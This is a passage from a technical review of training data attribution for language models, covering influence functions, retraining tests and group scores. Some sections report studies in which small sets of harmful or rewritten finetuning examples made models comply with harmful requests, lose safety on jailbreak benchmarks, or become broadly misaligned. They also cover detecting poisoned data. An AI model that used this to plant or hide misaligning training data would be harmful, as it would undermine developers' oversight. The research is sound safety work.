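For two points of grammar, the team also removed just the top 20,000 of these sentences. Accuracy on agreement between words like "this" and the noun that follows fell by 5.4 points more than with random removal, compared with 8.6 points when all 60,000 were removed. For subject-verb agreement, the figures were 1.9 and 3.2 points. In both cases, about 40% of the effect appeared only when the team also removed the sentences ranked 20,001 to 60,000. Influence functions can evidently find documents that matter far below the point where a person would stop reading. Dai and colleagues did not remove the top 500 alone, so their results don't show how much those contribute.

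The top-ranked sentences were also unrepresentative of the influential sentences as a whole. The table shows the percentage of direct evidence at different depths in the ranking.

| Point of grammar | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Top 10,000 | Top 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with words like "many" | 90.0 | 60.9 | 31.1 | 14.9 |
| "Ever" and similar words after "not" | 67.8 | 41.5 | 13.5 | 5.7 |
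| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 66.2 | 54.3 | 32.3 | 15.1 |
| Passive | 29.4 | 29.4 | 20.2 | 12.7 |
| "Themselves" after a relative clause | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Among the top 60,000 sentences for "there are", six out of seven are not examples of the construction. Someone who read only the top 100 would conclude that the model learns the construction almost entirely from examples of it.

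Each point of grammar had 60,000 influential sentences, too many to read, so Dai and colleagues compared the whole set with random sentences. The influential sentences met some of the structural conditions for the construction a median of 4.7 times as often as the random ones. The indirect evidence for related points of grammar overlapped by 11.7% on average, compared with 5.8% for unrelated points and about 2.5% expected for two random sets of this size.

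The drops in accuracy probably exaggerate how much the models had learned from these sentences. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but on one construction ("It's herself who Karen criticized") it fell from 55% to 6%, so the retrained models nearly always preferred the ungrammatical version. Removing the sentences that push most strongly toward the right answer leaves the ones that push toward the wrong answer, and the retrained models learn from those.

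Accuracy tended to drop less where the original models were more accurate. Dai and colleagues suggest that barely learned grammar depends on a small set of sentences or on fragile patterns. But redundancy could also explain the result, if the corpus contains so much evidence for well-learned grammar that plenty remains after 60,000 sentences are removed. Some of their other results fit this explanation. Removing 60,000 random examples of verb agreement across a phrase such as "a sketch of lights" left 87% of the examples in the corpus and made almost no difference to accuracy.

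## Retraining tests: do top-ranked documents account for the effect?

The most direct way to check a ranking is to remove the top-ranked documents, retrain the model and see how much of the behavior remains. If the behavior disappears, the ranking found documents that mattered. If it stays, the ranking may have been wrong, or the remaining documents may have been enough to produce it.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by starting with a known group of documents. They first remove the whole group and retrain to confirm that the behavior depends on it, as Berglund and colleagues did with the Pangolin descriptions. They then score the training data for the original model and check whether the group's documents rank near the top. Sindlinger and colleagues applied this design to pretraining, using both grammar and facts.

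### Finding the sentences that teach grammar

They trained GPT-2-type models, which are tiny by today's standards, on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of English text. With a parser, a program that labels grammatical structure, they looked for every sentence containing one of four constructions:

- quantifiers after "there are" ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars")
- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself")
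- words such as "anymore" that need a negation
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?")

For each construction, they trained a second model without those sentences. They tested both models on pairs like the ones above and counted a pair as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

With 5.6 billion tokens of training text, removing the sentences with words like "anymore" lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%. Accuracy on questions fell from 58.7% to 44.5%, and accuracy on reflexives also fell to chance or below. The exception was "there are", where removing the examples had a large effect only in models trained on little text. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their parser missed some examples and that the construction is easy to learn. Models may also have learned it from indirect evidence, which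 Dai and colleagues found to be plentiful for this construction.

The team then scored 5 million training sentences with three methods: a comparison of gradients without correcting for curvature; TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues used on a whole corpus; and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the final correction. They scored each sentence for both members of a test pair and ranked the sentences by the difference between the two scores, so that influence common to both members would cancel out.

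With the best method, up to 86% of the top 10 results for "there are" were examples of the construction. The share reached at most 51% for questions and negation, and 30% for reflexives. But BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, filled all ten places with reflexive examples, because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun.

Many of the other sentences in the top 10 were loosely relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", since both need a masculine pronoun. But for reflexives and negation, the method needed to compare the grammatical sentence with the ungrammatical one, and someone investigating a strange output often has only the output.

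The methods did better when judged by group averages. In most combinations of construction, method and corpus size, the removed sentences had a higher average score than the rest of the corpus. Reflexives were again an exception, even with K-FAC, which had the best top 10 for them. A method can therefore rank a few members of a group highly without scoring the group higher on average. A group can also score higher on average when few of its members rank near the top, which is why researchers have tried scoring groups directly.

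These conditions favored ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose properties that plausibly depend on specific examples, and they warn that other properties may depend more on interactions between documents. They also kept only the test pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which excludes every case where the rest of the corpus made up for the removed sentences. The scores could still reflect redundancy among the removed sentences, but not between those sentences and the rest of the corpus.

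The drop from 86% to 54% came from removing every sentence the parser found. No one tested removing only the ten highest-ranked sentences, and doing so might have changed nothing. Even a perfect top 10 therefore would not show that those ten sentences account for the effect.

### Facts that survive without their sentences

The group is much harder to define for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues used 7,731 facts that each link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model chose the right answer under three different wordings, and they tested only facts whose two entities appeared together at least 10 times in the training text. For each of these facts that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find naming both entities. They also removed sentences naming only one of them, unless that entity had 30,000 or more mentions.

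Removing all this text lowered the accuracy of the model trained on the general corpus by just 3.7 points, from 18.8% to 15.1%. The accuracy of a model trained on Wikipedia fell by 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%.

The net changes are small because gains partly offset the losses. The filtered model failed on 52 (46%) of the roughly 113 facts that the general model had learned, and on 261 (40%) of about 660 for Wikipedia. But the filtered models also got about 30 and 158 facts right, respectively, that the full models had got wrong. The team attributes such gains to competition between answers. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model is less likely to give Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic.

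Some of this movement is probably noise. The team trained each model once, and the full and filtered models read their data in different orders, so answers about barely learned facts could easily have switched between right and wrong. Retraining on the full data in a different order would show how many answers change when no documents are removed.

The rankings were poor at finding sentences that stated the facts the filtered models failed on. Sentences naming both entities in a fact made up at most 35% of the top 10 for the general corpus and 26% for Wikipedia. In K-FAC's Wikipedia rankings, 66% of the top 10 named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues had scaled every gradient to the same length, and they think the fragments ranked highly because this gives a single name more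 weight in a very short text.

The 35% and 26% figures probably understate how well the methods found the removed text. They count only sentences that name both entities, but the team also removed many sentences that name only one. Chang and colleagues' findings about common names suggest that even a sentence naming only Paris may help a model answer a question about France.

*Rewriting History* (2025), which proposes a general procedure for changing pretraining data and measuring what the model then learns, reports a similar pattern. It selected documents for each fact either because certain terms appeared together in them or by using a search method. Adding these documents generally helped models learn the fact, and removing them generally made it harder to learn but did not always prevent learning.

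*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested whether models carry facts over from English to Persian. After the researchers removed the Persian sentences that named both the subject and the object of a fact, the model still knew many of those facts in Persian. It might have transferred them from English, or the remaining Persian text might have contained enough evidence.

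Removing every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject lowered recall further. Removing random text did not account for the drop, so training on less Persian could not fully explain it. The study therefore concludes that the first removal had left evidence behind in sentences that mentioned the subject without the object. A researcher looking for statements of the fact would have left those sentences in.

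### Deleting the top-ranked examples

Outside these controlled tests, researchers usually have no known group of documents to remove, so they can only remove whatever ranks highest. Ruis and colleagues did this to check their method before applying it to pretraining data. They finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension, removed examples according to their influence, and retrained. They report that accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random or by gradient similarity. This shows that the highest-ranked examples mattered more than average, but not that they account for most of what the model learned.

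In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested ranking methods on a known group of examples and got much worse results. They finetuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. That model complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% for a model finetuned only on harmless examples, so the harmful group clearly caused the change. Yet the three gradient-based methods they tested ranked a harmful example first for at most 7.3% of queries, slightly below the 8% expected from picking an example at random.

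A simpler method, which compares the model's internal activations on the query and the training example, ranked a harmful example first 98% of the time but placed only about half of the 20 harmful examples in the top 20. With another model, Mistral, the figures were 96% and 16%, so a method can almost always find one member of a group and still miss most of the others.

The gradient-based methods in that study approximated the Hessian more crudely than EK-FAC does, and the models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the design. Li and colleagues attribute the results to approximation error, uncertain convergence, and a mismatch between changes in parameters and changes in behavior. As evidence of the mismatch, they show that harmful and harmless finetuning moved the parameters equally far. But influence functions also account for the direction of the movement, so equal distances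 are weak evidence against them.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They finetuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to find the examples that most encouraged or discouraged a behavior. They mainly studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They then deleted 2.5% of the finetuning data or doubled its weight, and retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples.

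Deleting or doubling the top-ranked documents had weak, unstable effects and sometimes pushed the behavior in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Other weights produced no consistent pattern either.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows their 7-billion-parameter model's safety scores on five benchmarks, with higher scores meaning safer. "Top-ranked" means the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal the most, and "rewritten" means the team replaced the responses with ones that discourage refusal.

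| Benchmark | All data | Top-ranked deleted | Random deleted | Top-ranked rewritten | Random rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.792 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.334 | 0.346 |
| DAN | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.643 | 0.567 | 0.520 |
| TrustLLM | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.728 | 0.445 | 0.573 |
| WildGuard | 0.937 | 0.947 | 0.921 | 0.514 | 0.677 |
| HarmBench | 0.841 | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the top-ranked examples lowered the score by 0.013 on average, while deleting random examples lowered it by 0.033. The effect was smaller for the top-ranked examples on all five benchmarks. Redundancy could explain why deletion had little effect, since a dataset with many refusals can lose some without much harm, but it doesn't obviously explain why the top-ranked examples mattered less than random ones. The differences are small enough that noise between training runs may explain them.

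Rewriting the same top-ranked examples had a far larger effect. It lowered the average score by 0.35, while rewriting random examples lowered it by 0.26. Rewriting 2.5% of the responses to encourage abstention raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of declining unanswerable questions from 47% to about 60%, compared with 50% when the examples were chosen at random. Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find good places to intervene even when reweighting the examples does little.

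This does not show that the original examples caused the behavior. As the team points out, rewriting an example changes its gradient, so the effect of rewriting does not test the influence score. An example that had no effect on the model could have a large one once rewritten. Rewriting has a much larger effect than deletion, possibly because a rewritten response can be one of the first examples of its kind, and the first examples have the most effect on the saturation curve.

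Smaller removals can also detectably affect individual outputs. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small model on 2 million tokens of literature and had it write passages in the style of various authors. Their method briefly trains one version of the model toward a passage and another away from it, then ranks the training sequences by how much their loss differs between the two. Retraining without the top 20, 50 or 100 sequences (0.1% to 0.6% of the data) raised the loss on the passage more than retraining without the same number chosen by three other methods.

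That retraining test covered only four generated passages and did not include random removal as a comparison. The training sequences also overlapped. Each was 256 tokens long and began 128 tokens after the previous one, so nearly all the text appeared in two sequences, and removing one sequence left its words in its neighbors.

In a separate test, Berdoz and colleagues took one extra training step on the top-ranked sequences and measured the relative change in the passage's probability. For literature, the change grew from 98% with one sequence to 471% with 20. For factual text from Wikipedia, it fell from 134% to 77%. They infer that style usually comes from many sequences, while a fact may depend mostly on one.

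### Harmful data with known labels

Finetuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It suits removal tests well because the bad examples are labeled and the behavior is easy to measure.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on four datasets that were each half benign and half bad. They scored every example with ordinary influence functions and with three methods based on a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". When they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, the trait became substantially weaker in every setting. When they trained on only the top 10–20%, the models could become much more "evil" than models trained on everything. For insecure code, the full dataset gave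 an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected subset gave one around ten times as high.

Kowal and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of the examples can dominate misalignment, but half of the full dataset was benign. If the top 10% consisted almost entirely of bad examples, training on it would produce a more misaligned model than training on the full dataset, even if all the bad examples were equally influential. The top 10% should be compared with an equally large random sample of bad examples. If that sample produced an equally misaligned model, the method would have distinguished bad examples from benign ones without identifying especially influential bad examples.

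*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that training on examples with higher influence scores produced more misalignment than training on examples with lower scores, which is some evidence that bad examples differ in their effect. Scores for how wrong and how assertive the advice was correlated somewhat with influence, but selecting examples by those scores worked less well than selecting by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models. This could be because many examples had nearly equal effects, so small errors decided their order, or because the models themselves differed.

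Some of the clearest figures come from a test in J Rosser and Dohun Lee's post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). Before trying to filter a real finetuning dataset, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each filtering method then removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples.

| How they chose what to remove | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
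|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

Random removal took out half of the harmful examples and left about three-quarters of the misalignment, as expected if the examples were redundant. EK-FAC took out 71% of the harmful examples and left 65% of the misalignment. The misalignment rate was 13.9% after random removal and 12.2% after EK-FAC removal. With 800 test answers per model, that difference is about one standard error, so there is little sign that EK-FAC reduced the behavior more than random removal did.

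The number of harmful examples removed does not fully explain the results. Selecting by change in activation removed slightly fewer harmful examples than EK-FAC did but left only half as much misalignment. Perhaps EK-FAC left in more of the examples that contribute most to misalignment, though repeating the runs with different seeds might shrink the gap. Either way, EK-FAC failed at least partly because it did not find the right documents, since removing the right ones eliminated the misalignment completely.

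### Missed documents or redundancy

If a behavior survives the removal of top-ranked documents, either the ranking missed the documents responsible, or the removed documents did contribute but the remaining ones were enough to produce the behavior without them.

A result from Kowal and colleagues shows how misleading a removal test can be in the second case. They finetuned a base model on a public collection of conversations, which raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67. When they trained on only the 5% of the data that one of their methods ranked as safest, the score was again 67, so removing the other 95% had no measurable effect on this ability. The model probably learned much the same thing from the removed conversations as from the 5%, so the unchanged score doesn't show that it could learn nothing from them about following instructions.

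Both readings can also be true at once. As the saturation curve showed, a ranking that finds half of a redundant group can look almost useless in a removal test, because the documents it missed can still produce most of the effect.

Training on only the removed documents is a good way to tell the readings apart. Suppose the top-ranked documents are 30 of the 300 paraphrases on that curve. Removing them lowers the behavior by 0.002, but training on them alone brings it to 0.45. If the top-ranked documents were instead 30 irrelevant ones, both numbers would be close to zero. Like the proposed test of the top 20 Pangolin paraphrases, this test needs a random control.

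Rosser and Lee's main experiment raises another possibility, that the behavior did not come from the dataset at all. They finetuned OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on about 25,000 examples and studied seven chatbot habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several methods, including EK-FAC, then removed the top 10% or 25% from each ranking and retrained. For nearly all the habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only refusal of harmful requests was clearly easier to filter out.

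Removing 2,500 examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only about 0.2% of the data, or 50 examples, paired "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern".

The team then finetuned the model on coding problems alone, and all the habits except refusal still appeared, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The influence may be spread over all the data, including the coding problems, or the starting model may already have learned these habits as part of how an assistant talks, so that almost any finetuning brings them out.

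The table shows what each explanation predicts for training on different parts of the data.

| Explanation | Top-ranked documents only | Equally many random documents | Documents on an unrelated subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking missed the documents responsible | Weak | As strong or stronger | Weak |
| The documents are redundant | Strong | Weaker | Weak |
| The starting model already had the behavior | Strong | Equally strong | Strong |
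| Every document contributes a little | No stronger than random | Similar | Similar |

The last two explanations are hard to separate with removal alone, so researchers also have to examine the model before finetuning. At that stage, OLMo often failed to act as an assistant, which made its habits hard to measure. When the team started its reasoning with "Okay, ", it behaved more like the finetuned model. For some habits the difference disappeared, so the model evidently had them before finetuning. For refusal, formatting and validating feelings, a reasonable gap remained.

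They also repeated two of the removal tests starting from an earlier checkpoint, which had not yet been trained on the reasoning and instruction data added late in OLMo's pretraining. Filtering worked somewhat better from this checkpoint, especially for validating feelings. This fits the idea that the later checkpoint had already learned some of the behavior before finetuning. If so, a ranking of only the finetuning data could not have included all of the behavior's sources, however accurate the scores were.

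The causal evidence is most convincing for refusal, because the team tested it in both directions. Removing the top-ranked examples weakened refusal, and adding the top 25% to the coding problems brought it back. Rosser and Lee think finetuning did teach the model something about validating feelings, yet filtering mostly failed there. Validating feelings is therefore the best candidate for thinly spread influence among the habits they studied, although a test with 100 questions could easily miss a modest effect of filtering.

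Scoring the remaining documents again after each removal could help settle such cases. On the saturation curve, removing 150 of the 300 paraphrases makes each remaining one about 20 times as influential, so a redundant group should rise in the ranking as its members are removed. Documents that a method cannot recognize would not be expected to rise.

Rosser and Lee used a language model to choose examples for the habit of presenting both sides, then removed more and more of them. The habit declined, but no faster than with random removal. The test did not include rescoring, because the language model scores each example by reading it, and removing other examples doesn't change that score. The matching declines suggest that the amount of finetuning mattered more than the choice of examples.

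## Scoring groups of documents instead of single ones

A group of documents can have a high score even if none of its members ranks highly. The simplest group score is the sum of the members' influence scores. That sum was a hundred times too small for a group of 99 identical copies of a training point, but summed scores may still rank groups correctly.

### How well summed scores rank groups

Koh and colleagues tested summed influence scores on logistic regression, a linear model that predicts the probability of each class. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group. They wanted to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, so they built most groups from points that had something in common. Some groups contained points with similar values of one feature, or points from the same cluster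 when the data was clustered by features or by gradients. Others contained only points with strong influence scores of the same sign, and the rest were random.

The summed scores ranked the groups nearly as retraining did, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The sums were usually smaller than the real effects, except for groups whose removal reduced the loss on a test example. Summed scores also worked fairly well for groups that arose naturally. In a dataset of sentence pairs by many crowdworkers, the correlation between each worker's summed score and the effect of removing that worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86.

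These results favor additive scores, because adding scores takes almost no compute. Once every document has a score, a researcher can compare thousands of candidate groups without computing another gradient, and retrain only for the most promising ones.

The wide range of group sizes made the test easier, though. The largest groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest, and removing more data usually changes a model more, so part of the correlation may simply reflect size. Size would not help someone compare several groups of 300 documents each.

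Koh and colleagues also showed that the correlation can break down, using artificial data in which each group consisted of copies of a single point. The factor missing from the sum, 1/(1 − mh) in the ridge regression example, was large for some groups and close to 1 for others, so a low sum no longer implied a small effect.

### Accounting for the group's own curvature

Write H for the Hessian of the total training loss, H_G for the part of it that the group supplies, and g_G for the sum of the group's gradients. Influence functions estimate the change in the parameters when the group is removed as

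H⁻¹ g_G

The one-step Newton estimate subtracts the group's curvature first:

(H − H_G)⁻¹ g_G

For the 99 copies, H is 100 and H_G is 99. The Newton estimate therefore divides by 1 where the influence function divides by 100, and it gives the correct total of 0.99. It is exact for any squared loss, and Koh and colleagues found it very accurate for logistic regression on most of their datasets. But each group needs its own matrix inversion, and a group's estimate is no longer the sum of its members' estimates, so comparing thousands of groups takes a lot of computation.

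Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a compromise that takes a Newton step for each training example separately and adds up the results. In logistic regression, this multiplies each example's influence by 1/(1 − h), where h is a version of its leverage. They removed groups of 0.1% to 5% of the data from five datasets of images, emails and sounds. The rescaled totals were close to the true effects in nearly every case, while the ordinary totals were usually too small.

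Their method also helps explain the earlier correlations. If all examples have similar rescaling factors, the ordinary sums are all too small by about the same factor, so they still rank the groups correctly. On a dataset of cat and dog pictures, however, the relation between the sum and the true effect depended on how Rubinstein and Hopkins had selected the groups, and ordinary sums ranked them wrongly. Rescaled sums remained accurate.

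Rescaling corrects the low scores of memorized documents but does little to correct for redundancy. In ridge regression, a rescaled score equals the exact leave-one-out effect, so the total for the 300 differently worded documents rises from 0.0006 to 0.245, compared with a true effect of 0.43. For the 99 identical copies, the total rises only from 0.0099 to 0.01.

The accuracy proof in *Rescaled Influence Functions* assumes that different examples contribute curvature in nearly unrelated directions. Its conditions hold for removing up to 49 of these 99 copies, but the rescaled total for removing 49 is only about half the true effect.

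*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) keeps the ordinary sum and adds a term for the curve in the parameters' path as the group loses weight. The term grows with the square of the group's share of the data, so it is negligible for one example but can be large for a group. For logistic regression with half of a set of handwritten digits removed, the term improved the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by more than 55%.

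For copies in ridge regression, Basu and colleagues' method amounts to the second-order correction that fell far short when mh was 0.99. It works better when redundancy is moderate. When mh is 0.3, it multiplies the sum by 1.3, while the correct factor is 1.43. For deep networks, Basu and colleagues found that neither their method nor the ordinary sum estimated group effects well.

### Interactions between pairs of documents

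Heo and colleagues correct the other linear approximation, which treats the query as changing at a constant rate as the parameters move. Let f be the loss on the query, so that lower is better, and let H_f be its Hessian. With H now the Hessian of the average training loss over n documents, document i shifts the parameters in proportion to

uᵢ = H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

If u_S is the sum of these shifts over a group S, the estimated effect of removing the group is

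change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f · u_S + (1/2n²) u_S · H_f u_S

The first part is the usual sum of individual scores. The second splits into one term for each pair of documents, including each document paired with itself:

κ(a, b) = u_a · H_f u_b

When H_f has only positive curvature, κ is positive if two documents shift the model in ways that affect the query similarly, and negative if the shifts affect it in opposing ways.

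For m identical copies, the first part grows in proportion to m and the second in proportion to m². Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parts are 0.01 · m and 0.00001 · m². Removing 300 copies then raises the loss by 3 + 0.9 = 3.9. Adding 300 copies instead reverses the sign of the first part but not the second, so the loss falls by 3 − 0.9 = 2.1. The second part therefore makes near-duplicates more harmful to remove as a group and less useful to add. The estimate fails for very large groups, since it implies that each copy added after the 500th makes the model worse.

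In logistic regression, κ is the product of the model's error on a, its error on b, and the similarity of their inputs. Similar examples with the same label are redundant, while similar examples with different labels complement each other because they sharpen the boundary between the classes. But the product of the errors becomes tiny once the model has learned both examples. If its error on each is 0.01, κ is a ten-thousandth of what it would be with errors of 1. The interaction between two paraphrases of a fact may therefore be hardest to detect when the model has learned the fact best.

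Heo and colleagues compared their estimate with retraining on six pairs of datasets and models, from logistic regression to a small image network. Each group contained a random example and its nearest neighbors by model output. Nearly all the groups had 400 members, so their size could not help rank them. The ordinary sum ranked them well for handwritten digits but barely correlated with retraining in the hardest cases. Adding the interaction term gave the best correlation in all six settings, with a gain of up to 0.67. Adding Basu and colleagues' term as well either made little difference or gave much worse results. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the path of the parameters, which need not be smooth in a neural network.

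Despite these gains, the interaction term barely corrects for the worst redundancy. When the query is a prediction that depends linearly on the parameters, as in the ridge regression example, H_f is zero and so is the term. If the query is instead half the squared error on the copied point, the ordinary sum predicts that removing all 99 copies will raise it by about 0.0001. Adding the interaction term changes the predicted increase to 0.00015, but the true increase is 0.5. The pairwise formula misses most of the effect because it still uses the Hessian computed with the copies in the training set.

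The largest experiment in the same paper compared ways of choosing training data. Heo and colleagues started with about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples, which teach a model to follow instructions. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5% of the examples and used them to finetune Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024. One method took the examples with the highest individual scores. Another chose examples one at a time and used the interaction term to lower the scores of any that resembled earlier choices. The table shows test scores for three of the tasks and the average over all seven.

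| Selection method | GSM8K (arithmetic) | AQuA (algebra) | SQuAD (reading) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Highest individual scores | 19.4 | 20.6 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| With interaction term | 52.7 | 30.9 | 79.9 | 66.9 |
| Similar text (RDS+) | 58.4 | 24.7 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

The two influence-based selections in the table used the same gradients, so the interaction term accounts for the difference between them. This is strong evidence that the examples at the top of a ranking can be redundant. It is less informative about tracing an existing behavior, because the team never removed a known group and compared the effect with the group's score.

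### When a total near zero hides large effects

A group's total can also be low because its members' scores cancel out. Suppose each of the 300 documents in one group scores 0.01, while a second group has 150 documents that score 1 and 150 that score −0.98. Both totals are 3, but removing only the positive half of the second group would change the model's result on the query by about 150.

Choi and colleagues distinguish these cases with projected Bregman information, which is half the variance of the scores within the group. It is zero for the first group and about 0.49 for the second. They also split groups into clusters whose contributions add up to the group's total. They tested this on random subsets, each a tenth of a digit dataset. The two clusters in each subset usually had unrelated patterns of influence on the ten digits, and in one example had opposite effects on several digits.

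In tests on three small models, random groups with more dispersion tended to have less accurate totals, measured against the PBRF, the local quantity that influence functions approximate. But a group with low dispersion can still have an inaccurate total. The 99 identical copies all have the same score, so their dispersion is zero even though their total is a hundred times too small.

Choi and colleagues' correction looks more useful for paraphrases than their dispersion measure does. In its simplest form, it keeps the direction in which removing the group would move the parameters, but recalculates the distance after subtracting the group's curvature. For identical copies, the Newton and influence estimates point in the same direction, so the correction recovers the full effect of 0.99. It requires measuring the group's curvature along only one direction, rather than inverting a new matrix.

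A more flexible version adjusts a separate distance for each cluster. Choi and colleagues measured accuracy with R², which also penalizes predictions of the wrong size. Going from one adjustable distance to two raised R² from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for an image network with 1% removed. However, all these groups were random, and the comparison was again with the PBRF. A harder test would remove groups of near-duplicates and compare the predictions with full retraining.

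### Searching for the most influential group

All these methods score a group that somebody has already chosen. Hu and colleagues study how to find the k training points whose joint removal would change the result for the query most. They prove that the quick approach of taking the k points with the highest individual scores can fail, even in linear regression with exact leave-one-out effects.

One of their examples contains two pairs of duplicate points. The points in one pair have large prediction errors and the largest individual effects, but removing the other pair, which has higher leverage, changes the prediction more. Removing both copies of a point with leverage h has 2(1 − h)/(1 − 2h) times the effect of removing one, which is 2.25 times if h is 0.1 and 11 times if h is 0.45. Removing a high-leverage pair can therefore change the prediction most even if each of its members has a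 much smaller individual effect.

Adaptive selection removes the most influential point, refits the model, scores the remaining points again and repeats. On a regression dataset about concrete and two classification tasks, it found more influential groups than ordinary top-k selection at every group size Hu and colleagues tried. Scoring the points again helps most with cancellation, since a point that would undo the effect of an earlier removal now gets a low score. But the search cannot reverse a bad first choice, so it too fails when the most influential single point is not in the most influential group, as with the duplicate pairs.

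For the same reason, adaptive selection would probably miss 300 paraphrases. On the saturation curve, removing one of them changes the behavior by 0.00005. If the corpus also contains unrelated documents with independent effects of 0.002, the search will remove all of those first. A paraphrase would reach an effect of 0.002 only after about 185 others had been removed, and nothing would lead the search to remove those 185.

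Better scores for single points do not necessarily lead to a better selection. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* shows that if a score favors many points from a few common kinds of data, the top k can cover fewer kinds than a random selection. In its experiments with small selections, estimated Shapley values did no better than chance and sometimes did worse. Ranking by score is more reliable once near-duplicates are removed and each kind of data is represented.

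Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a group by how much more uncertain the model's output on the query would be without it. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in nats. Ordinary training doesn't give a measure of uncertainty about the network's parameters, so they approximate the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which training examples are informative about the query if their gradients are related to the query's.

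This score is not additive. In the example with 99 copies, if the prior and the noise in each observation both have variance 1, removing one copy increases the entropy by 0.005 nats. Ninety-nine such increases total 0.5 nats, but removing all the copies together increases the entropy by 2.3 nats.

Calculating the score requires nearly the whole dataset, so Tailor and colleagues usually replace it with information gain, the amount the group would reduce uncertainty if the model trained on nothing else. A search that adds one example at a time is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the highest possible information gain. Once the search has picked one paraphrase, the others add little new information, so it picks documents about something else. The resulting list is more varied, but it leaves out most of the paraphrases, whose combined effect is in question.

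If the assumed noise is very large, each copy of a document removes only a little uncertainty, so the scores become almost additive again and the search does less to avoid duplicates. The scores also have no sign, so a document that makes a German reply less likely can score as highly as one that makes it more likely. Tailor and colleagues report results competitive with other methods, including in tests of finding deliberately poisoned training examples.

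### Where candidate groups come from

These searches are unlikely to assemble a large group of paraphrases, so somebody usually has to propose the group. The easiest way is to group documents by source, such as a website, author or data supplier. Developers often have this information already, and they can remove a whole source from the training data. Grouping by source would also keep together the lists of numbers in subliminal learning, but it would put 300 descriptions of Pangolin from 300 websites into 300 different groups.

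Grouping documents by meaning would put those descriptions together. A language model can sort documents by subject, or a program can convert them into vectors and cluster nearby ones. But documents with the same effect don't always share an obvious subject. For example, a cluster about a country might omit descriptions that name only its cities, as Meinke and Evans's do.

Grouping by gradient puts together documents that push the parameters in similar directions, whatever their apparent subject. In principle this could find both the city descriptions and the lists of numbers, but the gradient also reflects a document's wording and format. In the earlier calculation, each paraphrase's gradient had a shared part of length 1 and a wording part of length 20. The cosine similarity between two such gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is only 1/401, or about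 0.0025. Researchers often compress gradients to a few thousand numbers to save space. Unrelated gradients then typically have similarities of around 0.02 above or below zero by chance, so clustering would not find the paraphrases.

Koh and colleagues used both feature clusters and gradient clusters, but they pooled all kinds of groups when calculating correlations, so the results don't show which kind is best for finding a cause. The distance measure may matter less than whether the clusters are based on meaning or gradients. When Choi and colleagues clustered gradients by ordinary distance instead of a distance that accounts for curvature, their corrections were about as accurate, and the clustering took 0.3 seconds instead of 59.

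A practical approach is to group documents by meaning and then widen the group. For Pangolin, a researcher could collect the documents that describe the chatbot, add those about its maker, and check whether other documents from the same sources have unusually high average scores. Each step requires a guess about which documents belong together, and a poor guess can dilute the group's score or leave out many of the documents that belong in it.

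### Random groups as controls

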